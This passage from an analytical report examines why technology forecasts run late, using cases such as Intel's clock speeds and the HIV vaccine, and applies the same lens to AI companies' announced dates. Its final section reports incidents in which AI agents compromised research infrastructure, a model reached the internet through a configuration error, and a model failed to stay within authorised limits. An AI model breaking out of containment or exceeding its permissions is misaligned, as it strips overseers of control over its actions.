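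Even these sets are complete only for forecasts that someone can score. One of Fye's co-authors, Carie Mullins, had prepared an earlier study for the Pentagon. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) recounts that study's warning about forecasts with no date, measure or event that anyone could check. A researcher must either guess what such a forecast meant or drop it. For example, no one can show that a builder is late if the builder said only that a technology will "transform industry in the coming years".

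### How uncertain is a steady trend?

Trends may be the best guide to timing, and Farmer and Lafond worked out a formula for how far one can rely on them. They tested it on the costs of real technologies.

Their model follows the logarithm of the cost, so that equal steps mean equal percentage changes. Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount μ, called the drift, plus a random surprise:

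this year's log cost = last year's log cost + μ + surprise

The drift is negative when costs are falling. K is the standard deviation of the surprises, which is their typical size. Surprises are permanent in this model, so if a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price.

A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then about

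K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, is there because each year brings a new surprise and the surprises add up. The second is there because the forecaster has to estimate the drift from m years of data. A small mistake in that estimate becomes a large one over a long forecast, and this term grows with the square of the horizon. More past data reduces the second term but not the first.

Take an invented technology whose log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year, or about 9.5%, with K = 0.15 and 20 years of data. A company can sell its product profitably once the cost is 61% of today's. On the central path, that happens in year 5:

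e^(−0.10 × 5) ≈ 0.61

The company might reasonably announce that date. But the cost is as likely to be above the central path as below it, so year 5 is only an even bet. For an 84% chance, the central path has to be one standard deviation past the target:

0.10τ − 0.5 = 0.15 × √(τ + τ²/20)

The solution is about 11.3 years. The chances for other years follow from the same formula:

| Years from now | Chance that the cost is at or below 61% of today's |
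|---|---|
| 2.5 | 16% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 72% |
| 11.3 | 84% |
| 15 | 90% |

The uncertainty is greater on the late side. There is a 16% chance that the cost will already be low enough after 2.5 years, half the announced time, and the same chance that it will still be too high after 11.3 years, more than twice the announced time. If many companies in this position each announced year 5, about half would be late, and the late ones would tend to miss the date by more than the early ones beat it. Their average schedule ratio would be above 1 even though none of them had been optimistic. A poor record of punctuality can therefore arise without bias, when builders announce dates they have an even chance of meeting and customers treat those dates as commitments.

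Real costs are less predictable than this formula implies. Farmer and Lafond tested it by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from the data available at a past date and checking them against what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

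The reason appears to be that surprises come in runs. A year in which the cost falls unusually fast tends to be followed by another, so the surprises cancel out less than independent ones would. When Farmer and Lafond added a term for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. With their value for that term, the invented company would have to wait about 15.8 years, instead of 11.3, for its 84% chance.

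The wider ranges would have been useful for solar power. The drift and K in the invented case are close to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar panels. With 30 years of data, their fuller formula gives roughly a one-in-five chance of costs falling by 15% a year or more for a decade. None of the 2,900 projections came close to the actual fall. A forecaster who used the formula in 2010 would also have expected too slow a fall, about 10% a year, but would have considered the actual one quite possible. This comparison favors the model because its estimates use data up to 2013, and the model covers panels rather than whole installations.

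Extending a trend can also give dates that are too early. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) used solar costs up to 2009 to predict that electricity from home systems would cost 6 cents per kWh in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. DOE put the cost at 16 cents in 2017, so it had to fall another 25% in three years just to reach the top of that range. The two calculations may assume different sunshine and interest rates, but the gap is large.

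Farmer and Lafond's test also has a selection problem. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. The 13 they dropped included nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Excluding them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but it requires knowing each technology's full history. A company in its early years cannot know whether its costs will fall like those of solar panels or rise like those of nuclear power, so it faces more uncertainty than the model includes. Even among the 53, when forecasts looked more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied.

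The method also needs a cost to extrapolate, so it can't be used for a technology that nobody has sold yet. Experts are often the only source in that case, despite their poor record with costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes a way to use what they do know. The researchers asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much builders must adapt them to each site, rather than what the technology would cost. They then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies of that kind. For solar panels, onshore wind and one other type of solar plant, between 83% and 100% of the actual costs overlapped with the projected ranges. The researchers made this comparison after those costs had fallen, which is an easier test than predicting future costs.

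## What do the on-time cases have in common?

Forecasters expected cheap solar power too late and cheap nuclear power too early, so how well anyone can date a technology depends partly on the technology. The builders who met their dates worked in several different fields, but their projects had features in common that might explain why they finished on time:

| Case | Method working at the start | Agreed numerical test | Builder controlled the test | Parallel parts | Years to the date | Growing budget | Rival | Slack or changed target |
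|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip line widths, 1990s | Yes, for wider lines | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3 to 10 | Yes | Yes | Slack in the dates |
| Human genome sequence | Yes, but far too expensive | Yes | Yes | Yes | 16 | Yes | From 1998 | Narrower target |
| First COVID-19 vaccines | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Under 1 | Yes | Yes | Looser target for doses |
| IBM's chips of 2021 to 2023 | Yes, for fewer qubits | Yes | Yes | Unclear | 1 to 3 | Unclear | Yes | Different measure later |
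| Uranium bomb, from August 1944 | Mostly | No, but an explosion is unmistakable | No | Yes | 1 | Yes | Germany | No full-scale test |
| Polaris | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 to 9 | Yes | Soviet Union | Shorter range |
| Apollo | Partly | No, but a landing is unmistakable | No | Yes | 8.6 | Yes | Soviet Union | Slack |
| SunShot, large solar plants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | Mostly industry's money | Among manufacturers | Easier targets for homes and businesses |

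(Some entries are matters of judgement, especially those in the first column after the case.)

In all eight cases, something already worked on a smaller scale or in a simpler form, and there was competition. But many late projects also have rivals, money and promising prototypes, and a feature helps explain punctuality only if late projects tend to lack it. The most useful comparison is with a late project in the same field, because much else is the same.

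### Late results from the same fields

Intel once made two promises in the same sentence, of which it kept one early and has never kept the other. In June 2001, Intel (2001) announced experimental transistors with features 20 nm across and said they would let it build processors with a billion transistors, running at close to 20 GHz, in about 2007. In July 2006, Intel (2006) released a server processor with more than 1.7 billion transistors, which gives a schedule ratio of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on whether one counts to the start or end of 2007. But that processor ran at 1.6 GHz, and even the one that Intel (2024) called the world's fastest desktop processor ran at only 6.2 GHz.

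Intel made both promises on the same day, with the same budget and the same competitors, and anyone could check either number. None of those features can explain why it kept only one. Intel also had working experimental transistors that could switch more than a trillion times a second, 50 times as fast as it needed, but it had no way to run a billion of them at 20 GHz without overheating the chip.

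That problem became obvious within three years. According to TechSpot, Intel planned to launch a processor called Tejas in 2004 at 7 GHz or more, but an early sample had a heat rating of 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz. If heat rises in proportion to clock speed, then at 7 GHz the rating would have been

150 × 7 / 2.8 = 375 watts

and probably more, because faster clocks usually need a higher voltage. Intel cancelled Tejas in May 2004. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the power needed as the main reason why clock speeds stalled across the industry.

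IBM met its qubit targets while it was adding qubits to a single chip. It fell behind when it had to link chips together, and it dropped its plan for a nine-chip machine. The targets were still qubit counts that IBM checked itself, but the new machines depended on gates between chips, which failed much more often than gates within a chip.

The medical treatments that people promised in 2000, when the draft sequence appeared, are the late counterpart to the Human Genome Project. Like the sequencing centres, drug companies had money and rivals and could work in parallel, in their case on many diseases. But a sequencing centre could read about twice as many bases by buying a second machine, whereas a company that learns which gene contributes to a disease still has to find a safe drug that acts on it and test that drug on patients. This comparison is weaker than the Intel one because different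 people did the sequencing and the drug development, and nobody agreed on how many treatments would fulfil the promise.

### The HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and a way to mass-produce the virus. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to the text of her statement, which her official McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues.

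Other versions of this promise soon appeared. Officials wrote in *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a paper issued the same day, that a vaccine "should be ready" for clinical testing within two years, which is firmer than a hope. The report reprinted in Associated Press' *AP WAS THERE* gives two or three years. The timeline in the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* records a hope that a vaccine could be "produced within two years", which is much harder than having one ready to test.

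The journalist Charles Apple (2024), in *The Cause of Aids*, calls Heckler's AIDS vaccine forecast "woefully wrong". That is fair if the milestone is a working vaccine, which still doesn't exist. But Heckler forecast only a vaccine ready for testing, which could still fail its trials. The science journalist Judith Randal doubted at the time that even this lower standard would be met, according to MIT Technology Review.

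The HIV effort shared several features with the COVID-19 effort. Heckler called AIDS the government's "number-one health priority" and said the government had directed money and medical staff at the disease. Trials of either vaccine give a clear numerical result, and a regulator outside the company decides whether it is good enough.

The main difference was in the viruses. Most people who catch COVID-19 recover because their immune systems clear the infection, which suggested that a vaccine could train the immune system to do the same. People almost never clear HIV, so researchers had no natural recovery to imitate, and the virus also changes very quickly. Heckler was optimistic because researchers had recently learned to grow HIV in quantity. That was enough for a blood test, which she already had and hoped to make widely available within about six months, but researchers still didn't know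 how to protect anyone from the virus.

In all four fields, the builders who met their dates mostly had to repeat or enlarge something that already worked, while the late results needed a step that nobody had shown to be possible. This is the most convincing difference between the two groups, but it is easier to see in hindsight. For example, Intel's researchers said in 2001 that they had found no fundamental limit to making transistors smaller, and they were right, but heat turned out to be the limit that mattered.

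A missing step doesn't always make a project late. The Human Genome Project started without an affordable way to sequence a genome, but it had several techniques to develop and did not depend on any single one. Implosion was also unproven when Groves gave a date for the implosion bomb, and the first test came only about two weeks late.

### Why some technologies improve steadily

Enlarging something that works is hard when a change to one part upsets the others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a mathematical model of this. They treat a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. In the simplest version, changing any part affects d parts, counting itself. The model repeats the following steps:

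1. Pick a part at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that part and for the others it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise keep the old ones.

After many attempts, t, the cost of the whole technology falls roughly as

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. Taking γ as 1, the consequences for different values of d are:

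| Parts affected by each change (d) | Cost after twice as many attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 84% | 16 times | 10,000 times |

Progress slows because an improvement in one part can make another worse. Suppose each part's cost is already down to 10% of its maximum, and a new version's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the maximum. A new version of a part that doesn't affect any others is cheaper 10% of the time. If a change affects two parts, their combined cost falls only 2% of the time, and with three parts it falls 0.45% of the time.

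The number of parts does not affect the long-run rate in this model. A chip with a billion transistors can therefore improve quickly as long as engineers can change one part without disturbing much else. Clock speed seems to be the opposite, since raising it affects the heat, the voltage and the work each step can do.

In real technologies, some parts affect more of the design than others. McNerney and colleagues found that the part that improves most slowly eventually determines how fast the total cost falls, because the other parts become so cheap that this one accounts for most of it. If only one part is this slow, the total cost stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly when someone improves that part. If several parts are equally slow, their improvements come at different times and the total falls more smoothly. A builder can then predict the date of the next improvement with much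 more confidence.

McNerney and colleagues had not yet tested this prediction on real technologies. They acknowledge that γ is hard to measure separately and that engineers do better than random search. The model also leaves out engineers' ability to redesign a product so that its parts affect each other less. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this type ignore the exchange between science and technology. That is a serious omission for projects like the COVID-19 vaccines, which depended on earlier research into the spike protein.

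### Building the same thing many times

Bent Flyvbjerg's *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) identifies modularity and speed as the keys to making a venture larger. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on one another but only weakly on anything outside it. A fault in one solar panel, for instance, does not require redesigning the rest of the solar farm. Unlike the builders of a single large dam, a solar crew also installs the same panel thousands of times, so it can learn from the first hundred and install the rest faster.

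Intel could reach the transistor count of its 2006 processor largely by copying a small circuit. The chip had 24 megabytes of on-chip memory, of a type that normally uses six transistors per bit. At that rate, the memory would need about 1.2 billion transistors, around 70% of the chip's total, in almost identical cells. Copying these cells did not help raise the clock speed.

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types with the estimates at the time of the final decision to invest. The types it classed as modular, which were solar farms, wind farms, electricity transmission and pipelines, cost 12% more than estimated on average, compared with 54% for all the other types together. Costs overran by more than 50% in 8.3% of the modular projects and 18.7% of the others.

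Very large overruns were also much rarer among the modular projects. Among projects that exceeded their estimates, the team modelled the share with a cost ratio above x as proportional to x^(−α). Doubling x divides that share by about 6 for modular projects (α = 2.63), but only by about 2 for the others (α = 0.97). When α is below 1, the curve has no finite average, because enormous overruns are common enough to keep raising it. The average of past overruns is then a poor guide to the next project.

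These results probably exaggerate the benefit of modularity. The team had no accepted way to measure modularity, so they ranked the 23 types by average overrun and argued that the four with the smallest overruns were the modular ones. The top four would have beaten the rest whether or not they were modular. The dividing line also looks arbitrary, because roads count as non-modular with an average overrun of 15%, while pipelines count as modular with 14%. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects.

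Information technology projects make up more than half of the non-modular group and overrun by 73% on average. Without them, the non-modular average falls from 54% to about 33%. That is still well above the modular average of 12%, but the choice of groups could explain much of the remaining difference. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say other researchers should repeat the test with more and better data.

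The comparison also covers only cost, although the team collected schedule data too. A project can meet its date by overspending, as the Manhattan Project did. Defence projects in Flyvbjerg's data went 52% over budget on average and aerospace projects 60%, so Polaris and Apollo owed little of their punctuality to being easy kinds of project.

The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, offers some evidence on speed. It associates long construction times with higher cost overruns at dams and recommends building modules as fast as possible. But it also warns that cutting the planning phase to save time leads to failure, so the overlapping steps in the COVID-19 and bomb projects carried a risk.

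### Finishing sooner and declaring success sooner

Some of the shared features sped up the work, while others only made it easier to say that the work was done. Imagining a project without a feature helps show which kind it is. Americans would have waited longer for their injections if the vaccine makers had held off making doses until they had trial results, so early production saved time. Having NHGRI judge the human genome sequence did not save time, because biologists would have had the same sequence on the same day if an outside auditor had judged it.

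Parallel work, spare methods and extra money helped builders deliver sooner. The money mattered largely because it paid for the other two, as when the US government funded three ways of making bomb material at once. Slack in the original date helps a project survive a setback such as the Apollo fire, but it doesn't speed up the work. Control over what counts as success doesn't speed it up either, and helps a builder only when the definition is flexible. NHGRI could decide how many gaps a finished genome might have, but Intel could not have claimed that a 1.6 GHz chip met a 20 GHz target.

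Changing a target can make it easier to meet and also get a technology delivered sooner. Reducing the range of the first Polaris missile did both, since it put a weapon at sea earlier. HHS made its January 2021 date easier to meet by applying it only to the first doses of vaccine, but that change did not produce any more vaccine.

Numerical targets gave genome centres and chipmakers something precise to aim at and made failures like the 20 GHz processor impossible to hide. But a company can meet a target, such as a qubit count, without delivering much of what customers want.

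Competition probably explains speed better than punctuality. Celera's arrival appears to have brought the genome draft forward, and Sputnik led the Navy to accelerate Polaris. But competition also encourages builders to announce dates they cannot meet, and Intel had the same competitors when it promised 20 GHz. The length of the timeline explains even less, since the successful projects had anywhere from a few months to 16 years, and Heckler's missed two-year target falls well within that range.

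### What eight cases can show about cause

Eight features that a project either has or lacks can combine in 256 ways, but there are only eight cases, all chosen because they were more or less on time. The features also tend to occur together. A government frightened by a rival spends more, and the money pays for parallel work, so Polaris alone cannot show which of the three mattered.

Some shared features would appear by chance. Suppose that 80% of all ambitious projects, punctual or late, have a given feature. The chance that eight randomly chosen projects all have it is

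0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

If there are eight such features, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one is common to all eight projects is

1 − (1 − 0.17)⁸ ≈ 0.77

Someone who studied eight punctual projects would therefore probably find a common factor even if none of the features had any effect.

Comparing results from the same field removes only part of this problem. AstraZeneca had public money and a vaccine that targeted the same spike protein as Pfizer's, but it never got US authorisation.

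To separate causes from coincidences, researchers would need to record these features when builders announce their dates, before anyone knows which projects will be late, and include the late projects in the comparison. If they judge afterward, they can too easily decide that an on-time project's method already worked when the date was announced and that a late project's method lacked a crucial step.

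## Which of these features does AI development share?

AI companies have announced dates that are still in the future, so anyone can record the features of their projects now, before knowing which will be late. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a good subject because it has given dates for two results short of AGI. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a plan for a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The features of the punctual projects apply to these two targets, and to AGI, roughly as follows:

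| Feature | Research intern | Automated researcher | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method working at the start | Yes, for shorter tasks | Yes, for well-defined tasks | Disputed |
| Agreed numerical test | No | No | No |
| Builder controls the test | Yes | Yes, so far | No agreed judge |
| Parallel parts | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Years to the date | 0.9 | 2.4 | Varies by company |
| Growing budget | Yes | Yes, up to 2026 | Yes, up to 2026 |
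| Rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slack or changed target | Loose definition | Wording may have softened | Definitions vary |

### Money, rivals and parallel work

AI companies have had more money than most earlier builders. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electrical power the data centres use. That is about $47 billion per gigawatt, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped to cut to about $20 billion over five years. But OpenAI still has to find the money, and Altman said it would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year in revenue. By contrast, the Human Genome Project depended mainly on what Congress and a few other funders would pay.

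OpenAI also has strong rivals, including Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Competition could become weaker, however. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Parallel work is harder to judge. AI companies now use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, and can run thousands at once. OpenAI calculated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But research is harder to divide than genome sequencing because each step depends on others. OpenAI acknowledges that a failure at one step can hold up the whole process, and that the tasks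 agents do worst will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

This may explain a puzzle in the evidence from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying the company's research. Staff with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The staff may have been exaggerating, but both figures could be right. If agents made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up would be

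1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

The other 45% of the work would then take about 90% of the time, and even infinitely fast agents could raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2.

### Scaling laws as a planning tool

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts how well a model will perform from the resources used to train it. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their average error is called the loss. A simple scaling law for loss is

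loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computing used in training, and a and b come from the data. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing leaves 89% of the removable error (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving that error takes about a million times as much computing (2²⁰). These gains are expensive, but a company can predict them by training several small models, fitting the curve and estimating the loss of a far larger model before paying for it. If the company also knows when its chips and power will arrive, it can estimate when it will reach that loss.

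Scaling laws therefore help AI companies plan, as the rule of shrinking lengths to 0.7 times their previous size at each node helped chipmakers. They also have the same weakness. A chipmaker could hit its target line width and miss its target clock speed, and an AI company can know what a model's loss will be without knowing whether the model will be able to run a research project.

Outsiders have rarely been able to check such curves for the newest models. But in November 2026, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved and called on other companies to do the same, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI proposed using the measure to help control the pace of AI development, but outsiders could also use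 it to check whether a company is keeping to its own trend.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon comes closer to what builders promise. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's original chart showed this length doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

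METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not measure reliably beyond that point. Anthropic's model had its evaluation in March 2026, two years before OpenAI's date for an automated researcher. At one doubling every four months, the horizon in March 2028 would be

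16 × 2⁶ = 1,024 hours

or about six months of full-time work. At one doubling every seven months, which METR had found for 2019 to 2025, it would be only about 172 hours, or just over four weeks. The choice of trend therefore decides whether the chart seems to support OpenAI's date.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and the rest of its title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's summary gives part of the reason. Models keep improving at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding, because companies can train them by rewarding correct answers. They do worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

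In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that even the coding results are misleading, because real work is messier than a benchmark. He points out that from June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

A second OpenAI post with the title *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that seem at first to contradict him. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks without human help doubled for tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled for tasks of four to eight. One can estimate time horizons from these rates by assuming that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles:

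| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

(The calculation places the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.)

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The last row is very rough because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Researchers may also have given the agents different kinds of work as the year went on. Still, the estimate suggests how Naam and OpenAI could both be right, if agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. The 50% horizon of about two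 hours is also far below METR's 16 hours, which supports Naam's point about messy work. An AI researcher working alone for weeks would need high reliability at every step, so the slower 80% trend may matter more for the 2028 date.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

A single benchmark stops being useful once models score close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024.

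METR found a much sharper change inside Anthropic, estimating from the company's own version of the index that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Two years of progress at the old pace would take about 22 months at 1.1 times that pace and about eight months at 2.9 times.

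Part of the gap between Epoch's steady trend and METR's estimate comes from secret models. METR's data included several that Anthropic had not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the process of AI helping to build better AI.)

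Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but withholding the causes means that AI has no equivalent of the published chip roadmap.

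### The automated research intern

OpenAI's research intern is the best AI test case so far, because the company announced a date for it and that date has passed. The announcement was fairly loosely worded. The Decoder's report describes a system "designed to significantly accelerate human scientific research" but gives no task length or success rate. OpenAI later called the intern a "goal", while Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) reports that Altman had said OpenAI "would have" one. In this report's terms, the intern was a target, since it carried none of the penalties of a commitment.

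On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Counting from the livestream of 28 October 2025 to the end of September 2026:

schedule ratio = 313 days / 337 days ≈ 0.93

If "by September" means by the first day of the month, the ratio is 1.02. Under either reading, OpenAI was on time if its claim is true.

OpenAI's claim to have built an intern is harder to assess than its timing. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. IBM also judged its own qubit counts, but the meaning of 127 qubits is clear, whereas OpenAI did not specify how often an intern must succeed.

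Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October $2,400. Such heavy use shows that researchers find the agents useful, but use could rise without research going any faster.

The success rates are more informative and less flattering. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intern who needs help is still an intern, so this does not contradict OpenAI's definition. But the definition includes tasks of a few days, and the longest tasks for which OpenAI's text gives a number would take a person one working day. Even in October, agents working alone succeeded at only 35% of those. If a three-day task consisted of three such days,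 each with an independent 35% chance of success, an agent would complete it alone about 4% of the time:

0.35³ ≈ 0.04

Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and an agent may recover from a bad first day. Success rates also varied widely around the average. In October's figures, agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI seems to have built something like what it described by the date it gave. But it left open what would count as success, so the result is weak evidence that it can predict when it will reach a harder goal.

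The automated researcher is the harder goal. In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said that it differs from the intern in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. Getting it to work alone for longer means scaling up something that already works, as most of the builders who finished on time did. Working from a vague instruction such as "improve the model" may need a step that nobody has demonstrated. OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning up to August 2026, and METR's staff rejected every test that models designed.

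OpenAI's goal, as described, may already have become easier to meet. The Decoder reported that the 2025 plan was for a "fully autonomous AI researcher capable of running independent research projects". OpenAI's post of September 2026 describes an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". The first phrase is a journalist's summary, so OpenAI may not have changed its goal, and supervision is a sensible safeguard. Still, anyone judging in 2028 whether OpenAI met its date should keep both descriptions.

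### Forecasters who were too slow and builders who were too fast

Several well-informed people underestimated AI progress in 2026. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, judged that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Zvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and that METR's team had expected no substantial acceleration.

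After METR's study, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their dates earlier. Eli Lifland changed his median date for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given the acceleration that METR reported only about a 4% chance.

These revisions are weaker evidence than the benchmark results. The AI researcher Lifland forecast does not exist yet, so nobody knows which of his two dates was better. The forecasters also changed their minds largely because of one study. Its main estimate depends on the method used, and its best evidence is secret. Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

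Builders have also been too optimistic about AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September 2026 and counted one as correct, a gold-medal score in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies:

- Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
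- Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The site is unsigned and covers only the "loudest" predictions, so its one-in-five figure doesn't show how often builders are right. The verdicts also depend on definitions, since some agents were doing some kind of paid work in 2025. But Musk's prediction nearly amounted to a date for AGI, and it was wrong.

Forecasters underestimated how fast scores and research would improve, while builders predicted too early a date for AI to replace or surpass people. Because the two groups were predicting different things, AI can be improving faster than outsiders expected even though its effects arrive later than its builders say, much as Tichy's surveys would suggest.

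### Safety as a source of delay

Safety concerns can delay AI development, as they delayed some COVID-19 vaccine trials. In 2026 OpenAI stopped training runs because its models had broken out of the computer systems meant to contain them. On 20 July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an incident that also involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

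The pause slowed some models more than it slowed research as a whole. On 7 August OpenAI further restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because tests suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing that OpenAI gave to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving other work onto the freed machines. The total fell by about 2%, as calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

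In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that around the same time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November, however, Zvi was writing about OpenAI's release of Astra 6.2, so customers seem to have waited only weeks longer for a better Astra.

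A two-week delay would hardly affect a target date in 2028. OpenAI allowed itself 29 months for the automated researcher, so two extra weeks would give a schedule ratio of about 1.02. A year's halt would give 1.41. A halt that long has become easier to imagine now that Pachocki, who presented OpenAI's dates, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

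A deliberate slowdown would make the schedule ratio harder to interpret. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop development if it finds the risk unacceptable, so it could miss March 2028 even if its technical forecast was right. It could also blame safety for a delay that had another cause. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how far the work had got when OpenAI stopped it. Companies have some reason to keep that private. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that OpenAI announced its success only a day after acknowledging another incident of misbehaviour by its AI.

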